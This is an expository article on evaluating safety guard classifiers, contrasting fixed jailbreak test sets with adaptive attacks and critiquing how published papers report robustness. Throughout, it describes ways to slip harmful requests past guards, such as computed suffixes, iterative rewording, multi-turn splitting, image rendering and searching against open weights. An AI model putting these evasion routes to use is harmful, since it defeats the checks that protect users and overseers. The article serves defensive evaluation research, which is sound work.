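# Fixed Jailbreak Test Sets and Adaptive Attacks in Measuring the Robustness of Guard Models

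## Guard models and the two ways of testing their robustness

A guard model, or guard, is a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. Companies that build chatbots and other products on large language models run guards beside the main model to filter what users send and what the model writes back. The guard checks each text against a safety policy, a written description of the content that the system should not help with, such as instructions for making weapons or encouragement of self-harm. Many guards are open, meaning that their developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download and run. An attacker can therefore study an open guard in private before attacking a live system.

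Some users work hard to get past guard models with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that a model will produce what its developer meant it to withhold. Developers usually support the claim that a guard is robust by reporting its accuracy on a fixed set of known jailbreaks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such tests mislead, because a serious attacker tailors the input to the particular defence. They want tests in which the attack adapts to the defence.

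### From a text to a verdict

The main open families of guard models are Meta's Llama Guard, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Each starts from a general language model that the developer trained further for classification, and most output their verdict as ordinary text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

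*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic design of a guard model. The guard receives a numbered list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's message or the model's reply. It generates "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. The guard's score is the probability that it assigns to the first word it generates.

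Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) spells out the arithmetic. The guard answers Yes or No to the question whether a text violates a stated rule, and the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \alpha}{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \exp(LL(\text{No})/T) + 2\alpha}$$

where LL is the log likelihood of each answer and T and α are settings that soften the result: raising either one pulls the score towards one half. The published evaluation uses T = 1 and α = 0, which leaves the probability of Yes divided by the combined probability of Yes and No. If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.6 and No 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75. ShieldGemma produces one such score for each type of harm, and the highest of them becomes the overall score.

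The deployer then picks a threshold, and the guard flags any text that scores above it. A low threshold catches more harmful texts but also blocks more harmless ones, so the right setting depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how OpenAI's own systems handle areas such as biology and self-harm, where small, fast classifiers that miss little select texts for a slower reasoning model to review. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are a publicly available version of this slower check. They take the developer's own policy along with the text and write out their reasoning before giving a conclusion.

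Some guards give the deployer less to adjust. Qwen3Guard has three labels, safe, controversial and unsafe, and two modes. Strict mode treats controversial texts as unsafe and loose mode treats them as safe, so the deployer in effect chooses between two thresholds. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a paper about a competing product, objects that text labels leave no continuous score to tune. I doubt this is a hard limit for a guard with open weights, since anyone running the model can read the probability of the label token, much as Inan and colleagues do. The resulting scores would need testing to see whether they are fine-grained enough to be useful.

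A guard model can check the prompts sent to the main model, the replies it produces, or both. The deployer typically replaces whatever the guard flags with a stock refusal. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) tested this setup in *WildGuard* with a simulated chat service. They ran 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts and 250 harmless prompts of similar style through the chat model Tulu 2, using WildGuard to check both prompts and replies and substituting a refusal for anything it flagged. The share of harmful prompts that the model complied with fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 0.0% to 0.4%. This is a good result for a filter that leaves the main model unchanged, but the prompts existed before the test began, and the technique used to rewrite plain requests as jailbreaks had also produced part of WildGuard's training data.

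### Counting a guard's errors

Any test of a guard on labelled texts comes down to four counts. The numbers below are invented.

| | Guard flags | Guard clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless texts | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags, here 95 out of 100, or 95%. The miss rate, which some papers call the false negative rate, is the share of harmful texts that it doesn't flag, here 5%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the guard flags, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 95 out of 115, or about 83%.

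F1, the usual leaderboard score for guards, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 for the table is about 88%. Because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, a guard cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything in a set of mostly harmless texts. But F1 also depends on the proportion of harmful texts in the test set. If the set held only 100 harmless texts and the guard flagged 2 of them, recall and the false positive rate would not change, but F1 would rise to about 96%.

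Plain accuracy, the share of all texts that the guard labels correctly, has the same weakness in a worse form. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten open guards on 935 prompts that a guard should block and 510 that it should let through. A program that cleared every prompt would be right on 35% of them, and the weakest guard scored 38%. Young's separate figures for harmful and harmless prompts show how this can happen. The Llama Guard models labelled 97 to 99% of the harmless prompts correctly but caught between 4.5 and 21.8% of the harmful ones.

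F1 also depends on the threshold, as the Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another public set, strict mode does better, with 91.4 against 76.0. The boundary between safe and unsafe differs from set to set, so no single mode suits them all. The headline average of 90.0 over seven English prompt sets uses the better mode for each set, as the report acknowledges, but a deployer must choose a mode before the prompts arrive. With one mode used throughout, the average from the same table is about 86 for either mode, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen, a competing guard that the report ranks lower.

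AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.871 on benchmarks of harmful content, so on texts like those the guard ranks such a pair correctly about 87% of the time. Inan and colleagues prefer the area under the curve of precision against recall, which puts more weight on performance on the unsafe class. Both figures are useful for comparing guards before a threshold is chosen, but neither shows how many harmful texts will get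 through at the threshold in use, which is the number that matters to an attacker.

### Two measures of robustness

Let x₁ to xₙ be harmful prompts, each making one harmful request. Write s(x) for the guard's score on a text and τ for the threshold, and let 1[·] equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. On a fixed test set, a collection that someone wrote before the test and did not change in response to the guard, the measure is the average miss rate:

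$$M_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,s(x_i) \le \tau\,]$$

In a test with a fixed set, each prompt is tried on the guard once, and the prompts don't change in response to what the guard does. The set may consist of plain requests, well-known jailbreaks or unpublished prompts. Young found that guards do far worse on new prompts than on public ones.

An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs or optimises against the guard under test. It starts from a harmful request and looks for another wording, or some other permitted change, that the guard will clear. In the searches that Nasr and colleagues ran against detectors, the detector's score and its verdict went back to the attacking program after each attempt and guided the next one. Researchers settled on this kind of test in earlier work on image classifiers, where defences that had looked strong kept failing once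 attacks took their design into account. Let A_B(xᵢ) stand for all the permitted variants of request i that the attacker tries within a budget B, which may be a limit on queries, computing time or money. The measure is then the share of requests for which at least one variant gets through:

$$M_{\text{adaptive}}(B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{v \in A_B(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[\,s(v) \le \tau\,]$$

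The only new element is the maximum. If a guard flags 999 variants of a request but clears the thousandth, the whole request counts as a failure for the guard, because an attacker needs only one success.

Suppose the attacker may also submit the fixed prompts unchanged, so that each xᵢ belongs to its own set of variants. The maximum over a set cannot be smaller than the value at one of its members. If the guard clears xᵢ, the i-th term is therefore 1 in both formulas, and if the guard flags xᵢ, the term is 0 in the first and either 0 or 1 in the second. Adding up the terms gives

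$$M_{\text{adaptive}}(B) \ge M_{\text{fixed}}$$

with equality only when the search gets nothing past the guard that would not have passed anyway.

In practice, evaluators break the conditions without noticing. An evaluator who tests only modified prompts can get an adaptive miss rate below the fixed one, for instance because a clumsy attack makes the prompts look more suspicious than the originals. Both tests must also use the same threshold and the same unit of counting. If a fixed set has nine jailbreaks for one request, all of which the guard clears, and a single jailbreak for a second request, which it flags, the miss rate over prompts is 90%, but only one request in two gets through. Averaging within each request first, and then across requests, restores the inequality.

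The adaptive figure also has an upper limit. A real search covers only some of the permitted variants, so the figure cannot exceed the share of requests for which *any* permitted variant would get past the guard. Nasr and colleagues think a robustness test should aim to measure this worst case, and they assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power to come closer to it. A high adaptive figure shows that the guard fails, because the successful variants can be inspected, but a low one might mean either a strong guard or a poor search. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry and say that the most evaluators can do is try hard to break the defence and fail.

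Both formulas exclude harmless texts, so a guard that flagged everything would score a perfect zero on each. Neither figure therefore means much without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

### An invented example

Take the guard from the table again, with its 100 harmful requests and its false positive rate of 2%. The numbers that follow are invented too. The guard flags 95 of the requests as they stand and clears 5, so the miss rate on the fixed set is 5%. An evaluator now runs a search on the 95 flagged requests, with a set budget for each, and finds a variant that the guard clears for 80 of them. The 5 requests that needed no attack still count, and the miss rate under attack is

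$$\frac{5 + 80}{100} = 85\%$$

The bypass rate leaves those 5 out. It is the share of the requests flagged in their original form that the attack gets cleared:

$$\frac{80}{95} \approx 84\%$$

The two percentages are close here only because the guard missed so few requests before the attack. Suppose a second guard flags just 20 of the 100 requests, about what the better Llama Guard models managed on Young's harmful prompts, and the same search gets 4 of those 20 cleared. This guard lets through 84 requests, almost as many as the first guard's 85, but its bypass rate is only 20%, compared with 84%, because the rate excludes the 80 requests it missed without an attack. A bypass rate should therefore be reported with the original miss rate.

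An attack can also get past the guard and still fail. The chat model may refuse, or the reworded request may no longer ask for what the attacker wanted. Rao and colleagues counted replies from the chat model, so their 2.4% is an end-to-end figure, whereas the 85% above covers only the guard.

The first guard was identical in both tests, with the same weights and threshold, and it blocked the same 2% of harmless texts. Its developer could truthfully publish a miss rate of either 5% or 85%. What can the developer justifiably claim from each figure?

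## Defining the claim: attacker access, permitted changes and success

The 5% figure lets the developer say that the guard catches 95 of those 100 prompts when nobody alters them. The 85% figure applies when an attacker alters them, so it depends on who the attacker is and what the evaluator allowed them to do. A robustness claim is meaningful only if it specifies what the attacker can see, how the attacker may change a request, what counts as success, and how many harmless texts the guard flags at the threshold in use. For some guards, changing just one of these turns a near-perfect result into a total failure.

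### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. With access to scores, the attacker can submit any text and see the guard's score for each possible answer. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the verdict. White-box access includes the other two, because anyone who can run the model can also read its scores and verdicts.

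For a guard with published weights, white-box access is the natural default because the attacker can download the model and search for attacks without rate limits or the risk of being banned. Gradients may be the least useful part of that access. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend searches that work directly on text. Their searches against detectors, described earlier, used only scores and verdicts, even though only one of the four detectors was proprietary. This suggests that the main benefit of published weights to an attacker is the ability to score an unlimited number of attempts.

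An evaluator may still choose to test an open model against a weaker attacker. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight models with published weights but assumed an attacker who submits a single prompt and sees only the reply. This fairly describes someone typing into a hosted chatbot, but the results don't cover an attacker who first practises on a downloaded copy.

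Deployers can also withhold a guard's exact weights by fine-tuning an open guard on private data. Attackers must then optimise on the public version and hope that the result transfers. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that prompts optimised on a public pretrained model transferred best to the private models fine-tuned from it. By contrast, *Snare* (2026) tested three model families and found that suffixes (strings added to the end of a request) that worked on the base model never worked on versions adapted with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. However, the *Snare* adaptation was designed to defeat suffix attacks, unlike an ordinary fine-tune. Both results concern jailbreaks of models that write replies, so it is uncertain how far they apply to guards. Until someone tests the particular fine-tune, it is safer to treat it as weak protection.

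Keeping a guard's policy secret may protect it more than keeping its model secret. Guards such as gpt-oss-safeguard take the deployer's own policy as an input, so an attacker can have the weights without knowing the rules. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe a guard at Uber that compares each message with a list of the requests a particular assistant should handle. They had several language models attack it with three levels of knowledge: the general architecture, the exact model and prompt structure, or the word-for-word list. The list helped the attackers most, while the name of the model added nothing once they knew that a guard was present. Even when the most capable attacker had the list, the guard blocked over 85% of its attacks, compared with at least 90% in the other cases. These figures probably overstate the guard's robustness, since the attackers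 were commercial models whose own safety training interfered with their attacks. Knowing which model a guard uses is also a much weaker form of access than having a copy on which to search for successful attacks.

Nasr and colleagues measured more directly how much a secret helps a defence. They tested MELON, a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. MELON relies on a prompt that the attacker doesn't know. Their search succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of the defence and still succeeded 76% of the time with none. They follow the convention in computer security of assuming that the attacker knows the design, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence itself. A deployer who relies on a secret should report the attack success rate both when the attacker knows the secret and when the attacker doesn't.

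### What the attacker may change

The attacker might add text around a request, reword it, translate or encode it, or spread it over several messages. Added text is the easiest change to check because the original wording stays in place, but a test that allows only added text leaves out most of what people do when writing jailbreaks by hand. Rewording is closer to real attacks but harder to check.

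The choice of permitted changes matters even when they are all of one type. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) studies attacks that append text to mislead the guard about what it should be judging. Two defences that needed no training stopped every attack from the families used to train the paper's own guard, but let through about 23% of attacks from other families. The trained guard let through between 0.8% and 1.6% of those other attacks, compared with 75% for the original guard. The paper rightly limits its conclusion to the attack families it lists.

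Some changes put the request in a form the guard cannot read. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, rendered plainly worded harmful requests as images. WildGuard blocked all 100 requests as text and none as images, while Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 as text and none as images. Neither guard accepts images, so the test software dropped them before calling the guard, and no harmless images were blocked either. A guard built to handle images blocked 99 of the 100 requests in both forms. If the chat model accepts images, a robustness claim for a text-only guard must either state that it excludes images or count every harmful image as a miss.

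The guard must also receive the text exactly as the attacker sends it. When Zhang and colleagues disguised requests as code or formal logic, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 out of 100. It blocked 98 when the test software gave it the plain request behind the disguise, which no deployed guard would have. If an attacker spreads a request over several messages, a guard that checks each message separately may flag none of them, so the evaluator must state whether the guard receives the whole conversation. Maple and colleagues exclude multi-message attacks, and Pal and colleagues do not claim to protect against them.

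Whatever changes the evaluator permits, the harmful request must survive them. The easiest way to lower a guard's score is to take out the harm, and a search program that turns a request for a bomb recipe into a question about chemistry homework has beaten nothing. Let h(v, x) equal 1 if the variant v still makes the request x, and 0 if it doesn't. A variant then counts as getting past the guard only when

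$$\mathbf{1}[\,s(v) \le \tau\,] \times h(v, x) = 1$$

How to establish h depends on the change. For added text, a program can confirm that the original words are still there, and a person can check that the addition doesn't cancel them. For an encoded request, an evaluator can decode it and compare it with the original. For rewording and translation, a person or a second model must compare the two texts without knowing the guard's verdict. Maple and colleagues pair each altered prompt with its original and replace any invalid alteration with a valid prompt from another attack of the same type. Such replacement suits a benchmark that needs the same number of prompts for every model. In an adaptive test, it would hide the attacker's failures, so an invalid variant should count as an unsuccessful attempt.

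### What counts as success

An evaluator can count an attack as successful when the guard clears the harmful variant, or only when the model behind the guard also produces the harmful result. The first criterion measures the guard alone. The developer of an open guard can't publish a better figure, because they can't know which models other people will put behind it. The second criterion measures whether a particular system would give attackers what they want, which is what a deployer needs to know.

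A guard's miss rate can differ widely from the rate of harmful replies by the whole system. When the requests were rendered as images, both text-only guards missed all of them, whichever model they guarded. Zhang and colleagues judged 4% of the replies harmful when the model was Qwen3-VL 8B and about 60% when it was Pixtral 12B. Qwen refused most of the requests on its own, so the guards' 100% miss rate would greatly overstate the harm from that system.

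A model may also fail to understand a disguised request. Maple and colleagues found that three of the five larger models they tested gave fewer unsafe replies to altered prompts than to plain ones. The possible reasons they list are failure to interpret the altered prompt, real robustness, scoring errors, and refusals triggered by prompts that look like jailbreaks.

End-to-end figures can also overstate a guard's protection by crediting it with the chat model's own refusals. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests with images, a system with an image-reading guard refused 100 of 100 requests, and the guard accounted for 99 of those refusals. A system with a text-only guard refused 91, but the guard accounted for none of them. Replacing the chat model with a more compliant one would remove nearly all the protection in the system with the text-only guard. An evaluator can easily separate the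 two sources of refusals because a blocked request returns a stock refusal that can be counted by exact match. The most informative report therefore gives the guard-only rate, the end-to-end rate, and the rate for the same model with no guard.

"Harmful result" also needs a definition. Maple and colleagues note that some studies count any reply that isn't a refusal, some count any real attempt to answer, and others count only replies that fulfil the harmful aim. Their own standard separately rates whether the reply presents the act as acceptable and whether it gives practical help, since the same reply can contain both condemnation of a crime and instructions for committing it.

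Some attackers want a guard model to flag harmless content. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) counts an attack as successful when the guard model labels a slightly altered harmless image as unsafe. Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged none of the unaltered images, but it flagged between 77% and 99% of them after the paper's own attack, depending on the setting. An attacker could use this to shut ordinary users out of a service, and a low miss rate on harmful requests does not rule this out.

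### The threshold and the false positive rate

Suppose the evaluator in the earlier invented example may try three thresholds and runs a new search at each one. These numbers are also invented.

| Threshold | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful requests let through unaltered | Harmful requests let through under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2% | 5% | 85% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 2% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 0% | 3% |

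Someone who published only the bottom right figure could call the guard robust, even though it blocks 95 of every 100 harmless texts. As Maple and colleagues put it, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". Zhang and colleagues found that one real defence, which had the best safety figures on Google's Gemini models, refused between 74% and 100% of comparable harmless prompts.

The evaluator should fix the threshold before the attack begins. Afterwards, the evaluator knows the scores of the successful variants and can easily lower the threshold just enough to catch them. But the attack adapted to the old threshold, and a real attacker would search again at the new one. Catching the variants this way may also produce many more false positives, as it would have in Nasr and colleagues' tests, where many of the texts that got past detectors looked ordinary.

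The false positive rate means little unless the evaluator specifies the harmless texts used. WildGuard flagged about 13% of ordinary harmless prompts and 78% of harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, calculated from the differences that Zhang and colleagues report. In the simulated chat service described earlier, the system with WildGuard refused 0.4% of harmless prompts. A deployer should test with harmless texts like those its own users send, and may want a separate figure for those that look dangerous.

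*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, for example, defined success in advance as a bypass rate of at most 10%, with limits on how much worse the guard could become on ordinary texts. One trained version reached a bypass rate of 0.9% and its measured losses stayed within the limits, but the margins of error were too wide to confirm that the true losses did. Because the limits were already set, the paper had to report that part of the claim as unproven.

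### Writing the claim down

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a compact form for such a claim. They call it a probabilistic threat model, and it has three parts:

$$\mathcal{M} = (g, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$$

The success criterion, g, is a rule that takes the system's response and the original request and returns 1 if the response is one the evaluator wants to prevent. (The paper calls it s, but here s is the guard's score.) The distribution of goals, 𝒟, describes the harmful requests that the claim covers and how often each kind occurs. The conditions, 𝒞, are the attacker's information, resources and constraints.

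The definition concerns models that write replies, but it fits a guard if the verdict takes the place of the reply. Access, permitted changes and budget all belong in the conditions. So does the threshold, as a setting of the system under attack. The false positive rate has no place in the three parts, because the distribution contains only harmful requests, and the author of the claim has to state it alongside them. The quantity at issue is then

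$$\alpha(B) = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\text{at least one permitted variant in } A_B(x) \text{ succeeds}\big]$$

and the adaptive miss rate defined earlier is an estimate of it from n sampled requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the ideal success criterion from the judge used in its place, and the distribution of prompts from the sample an evaluator has. Judge errors, repeated attempts and badly chosen prompts can each change a success rate without any change in the system. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues. They found that answering would clearly violate the relevant policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. If a guard correctly allowed those two, the test would still count them as misses.

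The conditions should also settle whether the attacker optimises against the guard itself or transfers attacks from another model, and whether one form of words must serve for every request or each request gets its own. An imaginary open guard called Harbour, which checks prompts for a general chatbot, might come with this claim:

| Part | Harbour's claim |
|---|---|
| Success criterion | Harbour clears a variant, and two reviewers who don't know the verdict agree that it still makes the original request. |
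| Distribution of goals | Requests in English for practical help with weapons, fraud or hacking, in equal shares. The test samples 300 that Harbour's developer has never had. |
| Conditions: access | The attacker has Harbour's weights and policy, and optimises against Harbour directly. |
| Conditions: changes | The attacker may add text, reword, or translate into Spanish, separately for each request. Each variant is one text message, with no images. |
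| Conditions: budget and threshold | The attacker may score up to 20,000 variants per request. The threshold is 0.40, which the developer chose before the attack. |
| False positive rate | At that threshold, Harbour flags no more than 2% of 5,000 harmless messages from the chatbot's users. |
| Claim | The attacker succeeds on fewer than 30% of requests drawn from this distribution. |

An evaluator can try to refute this claim, and a reader can see that it doesn't cover French, long conversations or a larger budget. To make an end-to-end claim, a company would have to name its chat model in the conditions, count an attack as successful only if it produces a harmful reply, and run the test again with that model in place.

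## Scoring a guard on fixed sets of known jailbreak prompts

Testing a claim like Harbour's could mean scoring six million variants, 20,000 for each of 300 requests. Developers usually begin with a much smaller test, running the guard once over a public collection of jailbreak prompts and counting its mistakes. How useful that count is depends on where the prompts came from, and people and programs wrote most of them to fool a different kind of model.

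### Where the prompts came from

HarmBench, one of the best-known sets, contains the output of automated attacks on chat models. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on a sample of 210 HarmBench items, divided equally among ten attack methods aimed at models such as Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. One of the methods, GCG, uses a chat model's gradients to find a string of text that makes the model more likely to comply when it is added after a request. Another, PAIR, has one language model keep rewording a request until a second model answers it. A third is the plain request, so a tenth of the sample contains no jailbreak.

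JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar themes and keeps a public collection of jailbreak prompts that worked against particular chat models. In-the-wild collections hold prompts that people wrote by hand and shared online, often to get past ChatGPT. The adversarial part of WildGuardTest, which the Allen Institute for AI published with WildGuard, consists of plain requests that language models rewrote using tricks from real chatbot conversations. Unlike most other sets, it also includes harmless requests rewritten in the same way.

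For a guard, most of these prompts are at best transferred attacks, meaning they were optimised against one model and then tried on another. GCG, for example, computes a string to make Llama 2 begin a helpful answer. There is no particular reason that string would change a guard's classification, and the harmful request is still readable in the prompt.

Poly-Guard, also called GuardSet-X, is the exception among the common sets. To build it, Kang, Chen and colleagues (*POLY-GUARD*, 2025) collected more than 150 policy documents from eight fields, including finance, law and social media, and extracted over 1,000 safety rules. Language models with little safety training then wrote texts that break each rule, and a second round of prompting turned these into safe texts on the same topics. The set has more than 100,000 examples, some with additions meant to get past guards. Kang and colleagues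 began with three tactics, such as distracting the guard with an unrelated reasoning task, and then used the automated methods PAIR and AutoDAN to improve the additions with feedback from the models under attack.

### Running the guard

A guard should receive each text in the format its developer trained it on, but published comparisons often depart from this. Suleymanov and colleagues tested whether guards could recognise harmful replies, and gave most of the guards the user's prompt together with the chat model's reply. For Llama Guard 3, they put both into a single block, although the original Llama Guard design keeps the two speakers apart and tells the guard which one to assess. They gave xGuard only the prompt, so its verdict could not take into account whether the chat model had refused. They gave gpt-oss-safeguard a detailed version of the policy that the human annotators had used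 to label the replies, and they acknowledge that this is one reason for its strong result. The ranking therefore reflects these differences in input as well as the quality of the guards.

Length limits can distort scores in a similar way. The same tests cut WildGuard's input to 2,048 tokens by removing the end of anything longer. If the harmful part of a long jailbreak comes after the cutoff, the guard is marked wrong for missing text it never received.

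The evaluator also needs a rule for verdicts that the test software can't read. In *CourtGuard*, the software counted an xGuard output as "safe" if it was a long analysis with no category code, but recorded an unreadable ShieldGemma output as "unknown". For one chat model used as a judge, the results list 533 valid verdicts, yet the counts of right and wrong verdicts add up to 850. A reader can't tell how the missing verdicts entered the score. It is sensible to treat unreadable outputs as the deployed system does, so if that system lets the message through, the test should count the output as "safe". Whichever rule the evaluator uses, the report should give the number of unreadable verdicts.

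A score near zero is usually a reason to check the setup before concluding that the guard is weak. ShieldGemma 9B caught none of the 50 harmful replies in one of these sets, while the 2B version caught 34% and the 27B version 46%, all with the same prompt template. The 9B model may really be that bad, but an evaluator should read some of its raw outputs before saying so.

Many evaluators never explicitly choose a threshold and take whichever verdict the guard gives the higher probability. For a guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe", this amounts to a threshold of 0.5 on a score computed like ShieldGemma's. Kang and colleagues use only verdicts because several commercial guards don't provide scores, and because they see no clear evidence that the token probabilities of open guards are calibrated measures of risk. That is reasonable when comparing many products, but a deployer testing one open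 guard should still record the scores to see how the results would change at another threshold.

### Harmless prompts and the plain requests

The evaluator should run two further groups of texts at the same threshold. The first is the plain version of each harmful request, without the jailbreak. If the guard also passes the plain request as safe, the jailbreak didn't cause the miss, and the cause may be the guard's policy. Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 65.9% on Poly-Guard's texts about online communities but only 5.3% on those about the EU AI Act. Its standard policy covers subjects such as violent crime, privacy and hate speech, but has no category for AI systems that manipulate people, which the Act prohibits. Low recall on such texts reflects a gap in the policy's coverage, not the effect of an attack.

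The second group consists of harmless prompts, which should resemble the harmful ones as closely as possible. If every jailbreak in a test involves role play and none of the harmless prompts do, a guard could get a perfect score by flagging role play. WildGuardTest therefore includes harmless requests written in jailbreak form. Poly-Guard instead pairs harmful and safe prompts on the same topic, so a guard that reacts to alarming words will also flag the safe prompt in each pair.

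F1 is a poor substitute for looking at false positives directly. Kang and colleagues report that the small Llama Guard 3, with one billion parameters, has a higher average F1 than the version with eight billion, 48.5% against 42.3%, and conclude that small guards can be the better choice. But recall and F1 together determine precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{F_1 \times \text{recall}}{2 \times \text{recall} - F_1}$$

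The small model's precision was between 48% and 50% in every part of the benchmark. Poly-Guard has roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, so the model flagged harmless texts about as often as harmful ones, no better than chance. The larger model had a recall of only 7.5% on texts about code, but its precision there was about 86%, so it was at least responding to the content. A program that flagged every text would have had an F1 of about 67%, higher than either model's average.

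### What an average hides

Once a sound test has produced a verdict for every prompt, the evaluator must decide how to summarise the verdicts. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example of how this can go wrong. The paper presents a way to run guards on encrypted prompts that the server cannot read, and tests it with six families of jailbreaks. The encrypted guards reached the same decision as ordinary ones in 99.7% of cases, so the figures are a good guide to Llama Guard 3 itself. The chat model behind the guard was Llama 3 8B.

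| Attack family | What the attack does | Prompts or conversations | Cleared by Llama Guard 3 | Harmful replies, no guard | Harmful replies, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Adds a computed string | 100 | 3.0% | 13.0% | 2.0% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves a readable jailbreak | 100 | 21.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| In-the-wild | Uses jailbreaks written by hand | 1,000 | 33.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% |
| MultiJail | Uses other languages | 315 | 37.1% | 9.5% | 7.9% |
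| DrAttack | Breaks the request into parts | 100 | 39.0% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| ActorAttack | Spreads the request over a conversation | 600 | 98.5% | 16.3% | 16.2% |
| Average of the six | | | 38.7% | 11.0% | 7.1% |

Llama Guard 3 let through 38.7% of the attacks on average, but the rate varied widely by method. It stopped almost all of the GCG prompts but let through 98.5% of the ActorAttack conversations. An attacker with access to both methods would use ActorAttack, so the 98.5% rate is a better measure of the guard's robustness against that attacker than the average.

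The average also depends on choices unrelated to the guard. It gives each family equal weight, although the in-the-wild collection is ten times as large as the GCG set. Counting every prompt or conversation equally raises the figure to about 50%, mainly because 600 of the 2,215 items came from ActorAttack. Leaving ActorAttack out brings it down to about 27%. All three averages are correct, so a developer could pick whichever best suited their argument. Reporting the numbers for each family, with their sample sizes, leaves much less room for this.

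The gap probably arises because GCG adds a string to a request that remains readable, whereas ActorAttack builds up to its aim gradually, through messages that need not look harmful individually. Min and colleagues also tested two other guards, which detect jailbreaks from the chat model's internal workings, and both judged over 99% of the ActorAttack conversations safe.

The last two columns give end-to-end rates, where the chat model's own refusals can again be mistaken for blocks by the guard. With the guard in place, 16.2% of the ActorAttack conversations produced harmful replies, compared with 16.3% without it, so the guard had almost no effect. A guard-only rate can also mislead. JBShield, one of the two guards that use internal signals, blocked 54 of the 100 AutoDAN prompts, but the share of harmful replies stayed at 2% because the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

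Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 1.8%. The harmless prompts included 1,000 from OR-Bench, which tests whether a system refuses too readily, and 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval. This is a reasonable check, but neither source's prompts resemble the jailbreaks in form, so the rate could be considerably higher for harmless requests written in the style of an in-the-wild jailbreak.

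### Stored adaptive attacks

Some test sets contain prompts saved from adaptive attacks, but a good score on them does not show that a guard is robust against an adaptive attacker. The attack adapted only during the original search, and the saved prompts no longer change. A guard tested on them later faces one variant per request, written in response to a different target. In the notation used earlier, the set A_B(xᵢ) has a single member, so taking the maximum over it has no effect and the adaptive miss rate equals the fixed one.

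*CourtGuard* describes a system in which one language model argues that a reply breaks a written policy, another defends the reply, and a third gives a verdict. Its results include a column headed "Adaptive Attacks", but the column covers a fixed set of 50 items from earlier work on a different defence. The requests came from AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions, and Llama 2 70B wrote the replies. The attack adapted to Llama 2 70B using the probabilities that model assigned to possible next words. It used no output from CourtGuard or any other guard in the comparison.

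On these 50 items, the main version of CourtGuard scored 100%, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard 98%, Llama Guard 3 94% and Llama Guard 4 50%. Accuracy equals recall for every system in the column, so all 50 replies were harmful, and a program that flagged everything would also have scored 100%. Fifty items is a small sample even for a fixed set. If CourtGuard missed 5% of such replies in general, it would still have about a 1 in 13 chance of getting all 50 right.

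For a second set in the same paper, AdvBenchM, Suleymanov and colleagues used a modified version of the same attack to produce another 50 harmful replies, this time from DeepSeek R1. Llama Guard 4 caught 96% of them, nearly twice its rate on the older items. xGuard caught none, after catching 82% of the older ones. Which of the two guards appears to handle "adaptive attacks" better therefore depends on which saved texts are used to test them.

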